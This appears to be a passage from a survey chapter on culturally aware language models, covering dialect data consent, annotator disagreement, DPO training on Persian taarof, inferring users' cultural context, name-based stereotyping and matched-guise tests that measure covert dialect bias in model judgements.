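Consent is a problem for all of these sources except commissioned writing. Somebody who posts a joke for friends has not agreed to let a company train on it. Deas and colleagues warn that collecting more AAE without its speakers' consent and involvement could increase privacy risks and spread caricatures of the dialect. Mire and colleagues add that a model that processes AAE better could make it easier to monitor its speakers. An agreement with a community should therefore cover how the developer may use both the text and the finished model.

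Ownership can also be unclear after publication. Idahl and colleagues released their database under a licence that waives their own rights, but the underlying web pages keep their original terms. A community that wants to withdraw its material later needs a written right to do so and a record of where the text went. Deleting the text from a dataset does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

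### When people from one culture disagree

The three annotators in *Data Caricatures* were all native speakers of AAE with training in linguistics. They largely agreed on whether a text had features of the dialect, but hardly at all on whether it was appropriate or stereotyped. The usual measure of agreement is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of cases on which people agree and pₑ the share expected by chance. It was 0.75 for dialect features, 0.19 for appropriateness and −0.02 for stereotypes, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A developer who had asked only one of the three which texts to remove would have built a different dataset from each.

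Asking annotators better questions can remove some of the disagreement. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026) has annotators rate separately whether an answer is safe and whether it suits the local culture, since advice can be harmless and still rude. They may choose "unsure" but must explain why. Agreement was above 0.9 in Bangladesh and Singapore.

High agreement among annotators can also be a warning sign. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), people disagreed most about situations in their own country and agreed most about situations in culturally close countries. In their own country, they often recognised the expected behaviour but were more willing to do something else. Outsiders may agree with one another because they know only the rule, so a developer who picks annotators for their consistency could end up with a clichéd picture of the culture. Asking annotators "What would people expect?" and "What would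 you do?" separately avoids some of this problem.

The usual way to settle the remaining disagreement is to take a majority vote, which discards information that training could use. Suppose six out of ten people prefer answer A. With d = r(A) − r(B) and p as the share who prefer A, a reward model can minimise

loss = −[p log σ(d) + (1 − p) log σ(−d)].

The training loss is lowest when σ(d) = p, where p is the share of annotators who prefer one response and d is that response's score minus the other's. If 60% of annotators prefer one response, training stops widening the gap at d ≈ 0.41. A majority vote sets p to 1, so training keeps widening the gap as if everyone had agreed. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that merged labels reward a model equally for decisive choices whether people agreed or not, and recommends publishing each annotator's choices.

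Keeping the split in the data doesn't show which answer a particular user wants. If older people decline an offer twice and younger people accept it at once, a model that declines 60% of the time suits neither group, so the dataset also needs to record who gave each answer. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) reviews earlier work finding that individual moral values predict people's judgements better than age or nationality, but data on these values costs more to collect.

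### Two ways to train on the examples

Supervised fine-tuning shows a model a prompt x and a good answer y, and makes each token of that answer more probable. It minimises

loss = −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where π is the probability the model assigns to the next token. Instruction tuning is the most common use of this method. The model sees only what to do, so it has to infer what was wrong with its old answer.

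Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses a good answer y₊ and a bad answer y₋ to the same prompt. It needs no separate reward model, because it compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before training, π₀:

loss = −log σ(β[log(π(y₊|x)/π₀(y₊|x)) − log(π(y₋|x)/π₀(y₋|x))]).

The constant β controls how strongly a change from the old model counts. Suppose the old model gave the good answer a probability of 2% and the bad one 10%, and training changes these to 4% and 5%. These numbers are invented and far higher than the probability of any real paragraph. The good answer's probability has doubled and the bad one's has halved, so with β = 1 the bracket is log 2 − log ½ = log 4 ≈ 1.39. Since σ(1.39) = 0.8, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22.

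DPO suits etiquette well because the wrong answer is often fluent and friendly, so the model has to learn how it differs from the right one.

### Teaching a model *taarof*

Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025), in *We Politely Insist*, carried out the whole process for Persian *taarof*, from describing the convention to training a model on it. Their test, TaarofBench, has 450 role-play scenarios, which they based on academic and cultural sources and had five native speakers review. GPT-4 wrote some of the scenarios as variations on the originals. Each has the form

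I = {E, Rᵤ, Rₘ, C, U, A}.

E is the setting, Rᵤ and Rₘ are the roles of the user and the model, C is the background, U is what the user says and A is the expected behaviour. In one scenario, the setting is an office in Iran (E), the user is the boss (Rᵤ) and the model plays an employee (Rₘ). The boss gets up to pour some coffee (C) and asks "Do you want some coffee?" (U). The employee should decline at first (A).

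In 30% of the scenarios, *taarof* would be out of place. For example, when an employee brings a traditional tea to a meeting and offers it to the chief executive, refusing it could seem disrespectful. These cases help identify a model that has only learned to refuse everything. The model receives everything except A, the expected response, and replies in its own words. GPT-4 judges whether the reply matches A, and its judgments agreed with human ones on 94% of a sample of 50.

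The five models tested, all now old, were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 8B with extra training on Persian text. When *taarof* was appropriate, the models behaved as expected in 34% to 42% of cases, compared with 81.8% for native speakers, 60.0% for people of Iranian heritage and 42.3% for people with no Iranian background. When *taarof* was inappropriate, the models behaved as expected in 76% to 93% of cases, mainly because directness happened to be correct.

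Writing the prompts in Persian raised GPT-4o's score on the *taarof* scenarios by 33.1 points and DeepSeek's by 32.0, to 68.6%. The two Llama-based models gained 12.8 and 11.0 points. GPT-4o and DeepSeek therefore already contained much of the relevant information, but the English prompts didn't elicit it, even though they specified that the scene was in Iran. *CulturALL* (2026) found a similar but smaller effect across 14 languages, where translating culturally specific questions into English lowered accuracy by eight points. Prompting in Persian won't help an Iranian employee who has to write to her boss in English.

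A general politeness score would have hidden most of the failures. Polite Guard, an automatic classifier, rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% were appropriate. Even if the classifier approved every appropriate reply, it must also have approved at least

(84.5 − 41.7) / (100 − 41.7) ≈ 73%

of the inappropriate ones. Thanking a taxi driver warmly for a free ride is polite in English, but an Iranian passenger is supposed to insist on paying.

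Some correct replies also had bad reasons. GPT-4o insisted on paying for a woman's dinner on the grounds that it was customary "for the man to cover the meal". Nobody had told it that it was a man, and the *taarof* rule applies to both sexes.

Gohari Sadr and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 345 scenarios and kept another 105 for testing. They put all variations of a scenario in the same set so that the model couldn't score well by remembering a near-copy. The 532 training examples came from labelled replies by the five models and from pairs of good and bad replies that GPT-4 wrote and people filtered. The table shows the percentage of appropriate replies.

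| | *Taarof* expected | *Taarof* out of place | All test scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B before training | 37.2 | 63.0 | 43.8 |
| With 12 examples in the prompt | 57.6 | – | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.0 | 77.8 | 63.8 |
| DPO | 79.5 | 70.4 | 77.1 |

DPO more than doubled the score where *taarof* was expected and came close to the native speakers' 81.8%, though the native speakers had answered a different selection of scenarios. Putting 12 examples in the prompt did almost as well as supervised fine-tuning, falling short by about one scenario out of 78, so a developer should try the examples before paying for supervised fine-tuning.

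The middle column, which covers scenarios where *taarof* was out of place, gives reason for caution about DPO. Native speakers scored 90.9% on these, while the trained model still misjudged about three in ten, by using *taarof* too often or in some other way. The column covers only 27 scenarios, and the two training methods differ by only two of them. GPT-4 also wrote some of the training replies and graded the results, which may have favoured models that had learned its style. The experiment doesn't show whether the trained model would now apply *taarof* outside Iranian culture, for example by turning down coffee from a boss in Chicago.

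### Shared knowledge and lost local answers

Developers usually want a model to give the same facts in every language. If it knows in English what percentage of the human body is water, it should also know it in Korean. But some answers should vary by place. For example, a model should not tell everybody that the emergency number is 911. In October 2025, *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou) tested whether training a model to share facts across languages makes it worse at giving local answers.

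They applied four methods to Gemma 3 12B and measured the change in accuracy in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic. "Transfer" was the change on general academic questions. "Localisation" was the change on BLEnD questions with the place names removed, so that the language was the only clue to where the user lived.

All four methods improved transfer and reduced localisation. Training on translated instructions raised the academic score by 0.9 points and did the least harm to local answers. A method that makes the model's internal activations for a sentence and its translation more similar raised the academic score by 2.3 points. A DPO-based method, which teaches the model to prefer an answer in the user's language to the same answer in English, gained 1.9 points on academic questions and lost 3.4 on local ones. Using a steering vector towards English raised the academic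 score by only 0.3 points.

The training data explain part of the loss of localisation. Han and colleagues made the training examples by translating 6,000 English conversations, so a Korean prompt always came with an answer written for an English speaker. During training, the models increasingly chose American or British answers to non-English questions. But the steering vector also reduced localisation without any such training, so translated conversations can't be the only cause.

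Steering the models towards local answers in a later layer recovered some of the lost accuracy, but the most strongly aligned models never matched the original. Han and colleagues conclude that some cultural knowledge is permanently lost. The evidence does not establish this, because a different prompt or a little more training might still recover knowledge that one steering method could not.

In scoring localisation, Han and colleagues also assumed that language reveals location. They counted the answer from Spain as correct for questions in Spanish, although most Spanish speakers live elsewhere. A model that stopped assuming Spain would lose points even if it had good reason to be more cautious. The scores changed by only a few points in one model, but in the same direction for every method. A developer who trains a model to be consistent across languages should therefore measure local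 answers before and after training, and include conversations that people wrote in each language.

### One general model or several regional ones

Governments and companies have built models for particular countries and languages, partly in the hope that these will understand local users better. Among models of equal size, extra local data seems to help with facts. *MSQA* (2026) tested models on factual questions that people wrote in their own languages. Of two models with 1.7 billion parameters each, the French-focused CroissantLLM answered 13.1% correctly and the general multilingual model Qwen3 answered 3.6%. In the Indonesian test described above, only the Sailor models, which were trained specially for Indonesian, beat the model that combined translated and native text.

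Larger and newer general models can cancel this advantage. On VakyArth's multiple-choice questions, Gemma-4-31B beat the Indian-focused Sarvam-105B by nine points, although Sarvam is more than three times the size. When scores are averaged across the five phenomena, Sarvam led by about four points in Hindi, while Gemma led by about 18 in Malayalam. The Hindi lead could easily be chance, since there were around nine to 14 questions per phenomenon. But an Indian focus clearly doesn't guarantee good results in every Indian language.

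A model trained on more text in a language may also fail to learn its etiquette. Dorna, a version of Llama 3 8B with extra Persian training, scored 40.7% on the *taarof* scenarios, about a point below the ordinary Llama 3 8B. Training on a few hundred examples of *taarof* did improve performance.

The evidence for regional models is thin, and none of these comparisons separates the effect of regional training from the effects of model age, size and data quality. A country may still want its own model to keep control of the data, reduce token costs or avoid depending on a foreign supplier. If the only aim is better answers, a regional model needs to outperform a strong general model with local examples. Regional models also have cultural defaults, and one trained mainly on data from France could give a caller in Montreal the emergency number for Paris.

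## Fitting the answer to the user's culture without stereotyping

A model that has learned several sets of conventions still has to choose one each time it answers. Someone who asks in English how hot to set an oven may live in Chicago, Leeds or Mumbai, and may have grown up somewhere else.

### Ways to choose a convention

The model can go by the language of the prompt or a stated location, infer the user's background from other cues, ask the user, or write an answer that works under several conventions.

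The language of a prompt is always available as a clue to the user's culture, but it narrows the options a great deal for Icelandic and very little for Spanish or English. It is also not a reliable guide to which language the reply should use. *Do LLMs Speak the User's Language?* (2026) describes a test for bilingual users, mostly speakers of Korean and English. Its designers assume that a Korean speaker with limited English can follow short English phrases but finds a long or subtle explanation easier in Korean. If she asks in English what an English idiom means, the best reply on that assumption quotes the idiom and explains it in Korean. A user with native command of both languages gets a reply in the language of the question.

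A stated location is more direct, and *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) notes that applications often include it in the instructions that precede the user's message. It may also work better than language. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) cite a finding that asking a model to take a country's perspective brings its answers closer to that population's than writing in the country's language does. But Tao and colleagues found that the effect was uneven when they named countries in their survey prompts. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026), a study of relationship advice, cites evidence that simple role-play, in which the model is told to play a person from the country, may not be enough for cultural sensitivity.

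Location also shows only where somebody is. A Japanese tourist in Rome needs the Italian emergency number and prices in euros, but she probably still expects Japanese politeness. A model should therefore give the laws, prices and opening hours that apply where the user is, but use the forms of address and units the user is familiar with.

Inferring a user's background from cues saves them from explaining it in every conversation, but the inference can be wrong. Asking is more reliable and lets the user decide, though few people want to answer a question about their origins when they request a cake recipe. An answer that covers several conventions requires no information about the user, but it is longer, and it is impossible where the language forces a choice, as between the formal and informal French words for "you".

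### Calculating when to give both units

The Rational Speech Act model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman published in 2012, is one way to compare these options. It expresses Grice's reasoning in terms of probabilities. In the model, a speaker chooses words by estimating how a listener will interpret them, and the listener interprets them by estimating why the speaker chose them.

Suppose a table holds a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and a speaker who may use only one word says "blue". Literally, the word fits two objects equally well. But a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits only one. If speakers choose each word in proportion to how precisely it picks out the object they mean, then

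P("blue" | blue circle) = ½ / (½ + 1) = ⅓,  P("blue" | blue square) = ½ / (½ + ½) = ½.

A listener who started with no preference among the objects now gives the blue square a probability of ½ / (½ + ⅓) = 60%. The rise from 50% to 60% is a small implicature.

When a model answers a question, it is the speaker, and it may not know who is listening. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, keep the speaker's half of the theory and write

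P(y | X) = Σ P(y | X, B) P(B | X),

where X is the conversation so far, y is an answer and the sum runs over the user's possible backgrounds B. Suppose the conversation makes it 70% likely that the person with the oven is American and 30% likely that she is French. The model would use Fahrenheit 95% of the time for an American and 5% of the time for a French user. These numbers are invented. The probability of an answer in Fahrenheit is then

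0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.68.

The formula predicts how often the model uses Fahrenheit, not how often it should. A model that picked its unit at random with these probabilities would suit the user 0.68 × 0.7 + 0.32 × 0.3 ≈ 57% of the time. Always picking the more likely unit would raise this to 70%. Writing "350 °F (about 180 °C)" suits her either way and adds only a few characters.

Let p be the probability of the likelier unit, L the cost to the user of getting the wrong one and c the cost of reading a second number. A guess costs (1 − p)L on average, so giving both is better when

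c < (1 − p)L.

If the wrong unit is ten times as bad as an extra number, the model should give both units whenever p is below 0.9. In the example, guessing has an expected harm of 3, compared with 1 for giving both. If the user then mentions her kitchen in Ohio and p rises to 0.98, the expected harm of guessing falls to 0.2, so one unit is enough. For a child's fever, where a mix-up might be a hundred times as bad as a second number, the model should give both whenever p is below 0.99.

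The same comparison shows when a model should ask the user a question. Answering a short question about currency takes less effort than reading a list of prices in ten currencies.

### What CAPRI found

Miao and colleagues built a dataset called CAPRI to test whether models infer a user's background and then act on it. It has 4,992 conversations about 172 images, with users from ten countries: Brazil, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In one conversation, a customer contacts a help desk about a thermometer marked in both Fahrenheit and Celsius. She gives her name and telephone number, and later asks what temperature the thermometer shows. The right unit depends on whether the name and number are American or, say, French.

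Each conversation comes in six versions, with progressively stronger cues:

- the final question alone
- a conversation without cultural cues
- a conversation that stops after one cue, such as a name
- a conversation that stops after two cues
- the whole conversation with both cues
- a conversation in which the user says "I am from France"

Miao and colleagues had Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and several open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families answer a user's question with a number and a unit and, as a separate task, name the user's country. With one cue, the best model in each family named the country correctly about 80% of the time, and with two cues it was almost always right. These models' choice of units improved much more slowly. When the user stated her country outright, the gap between the two tasks narrowed for every family except Llama.

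The models failed even though the prompt told them to fit the answer to the user's cultural background. It did not tell them to work out what that background was. When the researchers added that instruction, the best models chose the right unit at least as often as they named the right country. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning also helped, but less. Even with the extra instruction, the smaller Qwen and Gemma models chose the right unit considerably less often than they named the right country.

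CAPRI's averages should be read against a baseline. Eight of the ten countries use metric units for every measurement in the test, and Britain uses them for temperature. Based on the published counts, a program that ignored the user and always answered in metric units and US dollars would be right in 74% of the conversations about measurements and prices. A model could therefore have a respectable average and still give every American the wrong temperature scale. People who played the chatbot chose the right unit 91% of the time, but this figure excludes participants whose answers were mostly wrong. The remaining participants scored 75% on American conversations mixed in as a check.

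The required format also allowed only one unit, so the models could not give more than one, which is the best answer according to the cost calculation when cues are weak. The models tested are small or built for speed, so the strongest current models, which usually reason before answering, may do better.

With no cues, the models' defaults were inconsistent. They mostly gave prices in dollars, and when they named a country, it was most often the United States (94% of the time for Qwen3-VL-32B), but they mostly used metric units. In a small trial with conversations about prices translated into Korean, French and Portuguese, Qwen3-VL-32B identified the country easily but still answered in dollars 29% of the time when given only the question. With the whole conversation and both cues, this fell to 5%.

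Miao and colleagues also asked about expressions with no official answer, such as whether 6 p.m. is afternoon or evening. The models' answers differed more between countries as they received more cues. This shows that the models are sensitive to culture, but the differences could be wrong, because the test had no local answers for comparison. Qwen, a Chinese company's model, changed its answers least when the user claimed to be from China or Israel, but the margin of error is too wide to conclude that it interprets time expressions as Chinese people do.

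Units of measurement are an easy case because a country usually has one right answer. The right tone for declining an invitation depends on the country, the occasion and who is inviting whom. In *Culturally-Aware Conversations*, Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested leading models on such choices of style, using raters from several cultures, and found that the models struggled to adapt.

### When a cue becomes a stereotype

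Instructing a model to work out where the user comes from is an easy way to correct its choice of measurement units. But it also makes the model guess every user's origins, and that guess can affect answers where it shouldn't.

Names are a common source of such guesses. Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Presumed Cultural Identity*, report OpenAI's finding that the most common single item in ChatGPT's memory of a user is the user's name. They gave models 900 first names from 30 countries and asked open questions about food, clothing and traditions. A second model judged whether each answer leaned towards the culture the name came from. They then calculated

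effect of the name = share leaning that way with the name − share without it.

Adding a name to the prompt raised the average share of answers that leaned towards the name's culture from 0.1% to 5% for clothing and from 6.1% to 9.8% for traditions. The effect was far larger for Japanese, Korean and Indian names, at 20% or more. The judge disagreed with human annotators on 9% of a sample of 300 answers, so the small effects are uncertain. The large effects are more reliable, because subtracting the share without a name removes errors that occur in both conditions.

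Models made a different mistake with names that are common in several countries. When Pawar and colleagues let models list several possible origins for a name and then made them pick one, the models recognised Canada as a possibility but chose another country for 92.5% of Canadian names. Guessing that a James is American is reasonable, because the United States has more than eight times Canada's population. The harm comes from acting on the guess, for example by telling a James in Toronto that Thanksgiving is in November.

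Wei, Zhou and colleagues found in *Yuki Gets Sushi, David Gets Steak?* that models recommended less healthy meals for names associated with Black, Hispanic or male people. *Name of Thrones*, a study of how models rank students, found that Western first names raised the perceived status of East and Southeast Asian students, particularly girls. Many families choose such names for convenience, so the names are poor evidence of anything about the student.

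A user's stated identity is better evidence than their name, but models may infer too much from it. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) reports that Llama replied partly or wholly in Spanish when users said they were Hispanic. A bicultural user who writes in English has given no sign of wanting Spanish. Another model, OLMo, often mentioned books about Black people, or health risks more common among them, even when the user had stated a different race.

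Weeber and colleagues compared six ways of revealing a user's age, gender or race, including names, direct statements and past conversations, using more than ten million answers from seven models. Direct statements generally produced larger differences between groups than subtler cues did, and which group fared better could depend on the cue. For example, Gemma-3-27B answered yes to a health question when given no information about the user or a male name, but no when given a female name. When users stated their gender in the first person, it answered no regardless of gender. A developer who tests only direct statements may overestimate the bias that most users meet, because few people begin a chat by stating their race and gender.

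Fuller profiles do not solve the problem. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, took 1,000 people who had answered the World Values Survey and had seven models predict their answers to 55 questions. The models received either no information, a profile with details such as age, education and continent, or an invented conversation that reflected the profile. The researchers then calculated the share of people for whom the prediction was more typical of their group than they were themselves:

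H = (1/N) Σ 1[d(mᵤ, g) < d(hᵤ, g)].

Here mᵤ is the model's set of answers for person u, hᵤ is that person's real answers, g is the group's median answers, and d is the distance between two sets. The bracket equals 1 when the statement inside it is true. Replacing each person's answers with those of a random member of the same group gives about 50%. GPT-5.1 reached 80.8% with a profile.

Zhong and colleagues call this stereotyping, but an accurate statistician would also produce a high H, because the middle of a man's group is the best guess if you know only his age, education and continent. A low H also doesn't show that a model predicts the individual well. Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest H, 28%, and its predictions also had the weakest correlation with people's real answers. Conversations cut GPT-5.1's H to 32.4%, but its correlation with the real answers was between 0.54 and 0.57, compared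 with 0.58 when it had no information about the person.

Adding the profile raised GPT-5.1's correlation only from 0.58 to 0.61. A developer who adds demographic details to a prompt gets slightly better predictions on average, but the model treats most people as typical. That is a poor basis for career advice when the model can simply ask the user what she wants.

### When the convention itself ranks people

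A model that understands the user's culture correctly can still do harm, because some conventions place one person below another. Suppose a landlord in an Indian city wants a tactful message telling an applicant from a low caste that the flat is no longer available, or a newly married woman asks how to behave at dinner with her husband's parents, in a family where the women eat last. A model that knows the local customs could help with both requests, and developers need to decide whether it should.

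One position is that the model should follow local norms. The best argument for this is that users bear the consequences of the advice. If the new wife follows a foreign company's idea of equality and offends the household, the company will not be there to help her. Developers in a few rich cities also have no obvious authority to reform other people's families. In 1947 the American Anthropological Association raised a similar worry when it warned the United Nations against basing a declaration of human rights on Western values alone. The weakness of this position is that local people, such as the landlord and the applicant for the flat, can have conflicting interests, and those who describe a custom to outsiders are often the ones it favours.

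A second position is that the model should uphold universal rights. People at the bottom of a social hierarchy rarely had a say in it, and many have fought it in their own countries. India's constitution, in force since 1950, abolished untouchability, so a model that refuses to help exclude a low-caste tenant is following a principle India itself has adopted. But it is hard to decide what violates a right. A ban on every mark of rank would rule out Japanese honorifics, which most speakers treat as ordinary courtesy. A refusal can also hurt the person it was meant to protect, since the new wife would still have to get through dinner, but without the model's help.

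The model can avoid some of these problems by describing a norm without enacting it. It can tell her what her in-laws probably expect, that many families have dropped the custom, and how she might raise the subject with her husband. This works for answering questions but less well for drafting. A letter in Hindi to her father-in-law must use one of three words for "you", and the choice expresses his standing relative to hers, so the model can't write the letter without enacting a norm.

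The remaining position is to let users choose. Adults know their own circumstances better than a developer does, and the same woman may want traditional forms for a wedding invitation and equal ones at the office. But a model needs a default before anyone has chosen. A more serious problem is that the harm from a user's choice may fall entirely on someone else, as when a landlord's choice denies an applicant a home.

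Whom a convention disadvantages therefore matters more than where it comes from. When users ask about their own conduct, the model should describe the norm and help with whatever they decide. When its output would disadvantage somebody outside the conversation, or when the model is ranking applicants, equal treatment should take priority over custom. Some cases remain hard under this rule. Parents who want help teaching a daughter to defer to her brothers are deciding for someone else, but the law gives them wide authority over her.

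OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, contains principles that support each side. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which introduced the version of October 29, 2026, explains that models must understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a case. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the Spec's value of care includes following relevant social norms, while harm minimisation includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. The landlord could appeal to care and the applicant to harm minimisation. Users direct the model only within boundaries set by OpenAI and the application's developer. This favours the applicant but doesn't settle which social norms are relevant.

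Worked examples could settle such questions. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about difficult cases. He considers the new version similar in substance to the old one.

The new Spec also has a subsection on how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to infer what a user wants. That makes it more important for users to know what the model has assumed. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does, so that they can challenge unfairness. Pawar and colleagues likewise want models trained to reveal the assumptions behind a personalised answer. For everyday matters, a few words are enough. If a model writes "prices in euros, since you mentioned Lyon", a user who is only visiting can correct it.

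## Testing whether dialect changes decisions about people

People can correct a model's assumption about them only if they see it, as in "prices in euros, since you mentioned Lyon". A job applicant rarely sees what a model wrote about her, so she can't tell whether her dialect counted against her. Researchers test whether dialect affects a model's judgements by giving it the same message in two dialects and comparing how it judges the speaker.

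### The matched guise test

The method comes from sociolinguistics, the study of how language varies between social groups. Wallace Lambert and colleagues described it in 1960. Listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects and rate each speaker on traits such as intelligence. In the strictest version, one person makes both recordings, so a difference in the ratings can't come from a difference between two voices. These experiments have found that American listeners identify AAE speakers as Black more often than chance and attach racial stereotypes to them, even when nobody has mentioned race.

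Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the test for language models. They put a text into a prompt such as "A person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability of each possible next word. In one pair, the AAE text begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and the standard English text has "am" in place of "be". The score for a word x is

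q(x) = (1/n) Σ log [P(x | AAE textᵢ) / P(x | standard textᵢ)],

where n is the number of pairs. A positive score means that the model associates the word more strongly with AAE.

In an invented example with two pairs of texts and the word "lazy", the model gives "lazy" a probability of 4% after the first pair's AAE text and 2% after its standard one. In the second pair, it gives 3% after both. The score is (log 2 + log 1)/2 ≈ 0.35, so "lazy" is on average about 1.4 times as likely after the AAE texts.

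Because the score uses ratios, it doesn't depend on how often a model says "lazy" in general. But a rise from 0.02% to 0.04% counts as much as a rise from 20% to 40%. A high score is evidence that dialect changed the model's judgement, though the model may still rarely call the speaker lazy.

The test does not require an agreed right answer, because two messages with the same meaning give no reason to judge their speakers differently. It also separates overt bias, which appears when a prompt names a group, from covert bias, which appears when the prompt contains only a cue such as dialect.

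### Stereotypes, jobs and verdicts

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They used 2,019 AAE tweets with standard English translations, and also unrelated tweets in each dialect. They took 37 trait adjectives from a series of studies, begun in 1933, in which Americans chose the words that best described various ethnic groups.

When the prompt named Black people, GPT-4 associated them most strongly with the adjectives "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". When the prompt contained AAE and didn't mention race, the top five were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Across the models whose full rankings the researchers could obtain, the covert associations were closest to the human stereotypes of 1933 and furthest from those of 2012.

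Hofmann and colleagues describe the models' covert stereotypes as more negative than any human stereotypes about African Americans recorded in experiments. This comparison is inexact because participants in those experiments chose words they thought described a group, whereas the models' top words are those whose probability rose most when the dialect changed. The contrast between GPT-4's overt and covert associations is more reliable because the researchers calculated both with the same kind of score.

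They scored 84 occupations in the same way. The models associated jobs such as cook, soldier and guard most with AAE, and jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist least. Occupations that scored 0.1 higher had prestige ratings that were, on average, 0.78 points lower on a nine-point scale. The scores accounted for 19% of the variation in prestige. For GPT-3.5 alone, the trend was in the same direction but too weak to be statistically significant.

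In two further experiments, the models acted as judges. The prompt said that someone was accused of a crime, or had committed first-degree murder, and quoted a tweet unrelated to any crime as the defendant's statement. The researchers adjusted the probabilities of "convicted" and "acquitted", or of "death" and "life", for how likely each word was without the tweet, then counted the more probable word as the decision. The table shows the percentage of decisions that went against the defendant. The breakdown by model comes from the preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024).

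| | Convicted, AAE | Convicted, standard | Death sentence, AAE | Death sentence, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67.3 | 63.6 | 39.4 | 29.2 |
| RoBERTa | 72.7 | 60.9 | 33.4 | 30.0 |
| T5 | – | – | 13.1 | 13.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-4 | 49.8 | 35.3 | 10.5 | 6.2 |
| All models | 68.7 | 62.1 | 27.7 | 22.8 |

Because the older models supplied most of the decisions, the last row understates the conviction gap for GPT-3.5 (18 points) and GPT-4 (14.5 points). The base versions of RoBERTa and T5 were exceptions, choosing death less often for AAE speakers. The percentages are weak evidence of how a court would use such a model, since no court would ask for a verdict based on one unrelated tweet. But the paired statements were designed to differ only in dialect, and that difference changed the outcome.

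### Model size and preference training

Larger models predicted AAE text better, but their covert stereotypes were generally stronger. To measure stereotype strength, Hofmann and colleagues took the average score of the adjectives in the 1933 stereotype and subtracted the average score of the other adjectives. The difference rose from 0.005 in the smallest T5 model to 0.113 in the largest, and from 0.118 to 0.166 in RoBERTa, but hardly changed with size in GPT-2. For GPT-3.5 it was 0.187, which means that AAE made the stereotypical adjectives about 21% more likely relative to the others.

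Preference training improved the models' overt associations with Black people, which are those produced when the prompt names the group. The top overt associations of GPT-3, which had no such training, included "aggressive" and "lazy", while those of GPT-3.5 were all positive. The covert measure did not differ significantly between GPT-3 (0.153) and GPT-3.5 (0.187). Preference training therefore widened the gap between overt and covert bias by reducing overt bias, and there is no good evidence here that it increased covert bias.

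Hofmann and colleagues think this happened because people recognise and remove open racism when they filter training text and rate answers. The usual preference datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat speakers of AAE and standard English equally, and the reward models that Mire and colleagues tested were less accurate on AAE. A developer who tests only prompts that name a race would see steady improvement and miss the bias that dialect triggers.

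### Names and dialect in newer models

In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models newer than or comparable to GPT-4, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick, between January and March 2026. The models answered yes-or-no questions about the writer of a short text, such as whether the person was hireable.

In one experiment, Törnberg varied only the first name, inserting names typical of five ethnic groups into 211 bland introductions, such as "I enjoy quiet moments at home. Routine suits me fine." To test dialect in the other experiment, Törnberg wrote 15 introductions and 20 angry or frustrated messages in standard English, then converted them into AAE by applying nine grammatical features. The table shows the difference in "yes" answers, in percentage points, averaged over the 19 models.

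| | Black names minus White names | AAE minus standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Hireable | +3.1 | −30.5 |
| Professional tone | −0.9 | −77.4 |
| Educated speaker | −2.0 | −68.8 |
| Self-disciplined | −6.0 | −14.8 |
| Poor | +0.5 | +7.8 |

All 19 models rated the AAE writers as less hireable, and the difference was significant in 14 of them. All 19 also rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with White names, although the difference was not significant in any single model. Arab names had an advantage of 7.6 points and Asian names 3.0, while Hispanic names had none. By contrast, when researchers send matched applications to human employers, applicants with minority names tend to get fewer replies.

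Llama 4 Maverick had some of the largest dialect gaps. It found a professional tone in 94% of the standard introductions and in none of the AAE ones. It also linked 22% of the AAE introductions to prison, but none of the standard ones.

Törnberg suggests that developers trained their models against name-based bias in hiring and overcorrected. Anyone can check for that bias by replacing "Emily" with "Lakisha", whereas bias against a dialect is harder to spot. The explanation is plausible but untested, and testing it would require comparing the same models before and after such training. It could account for the plus sign in the first row of the table. However, the values in the columns differ mostly in size, and a simpler explanation for that is that a name is one word while dialect affects nearly every sentence.

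The preference for minority applicants may not be stable either. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that open models favoured non-White candidates when a job advertisement used inclusive language, and penalised them when it used exclusionary wording about "cultural fit". An employer who swaps the names on some CVs and finds no penalty therefore can't assume the same result for other advertisements. Swapping names also doesn't test whether dialect affects the decision.

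### Rating two speakers side by side

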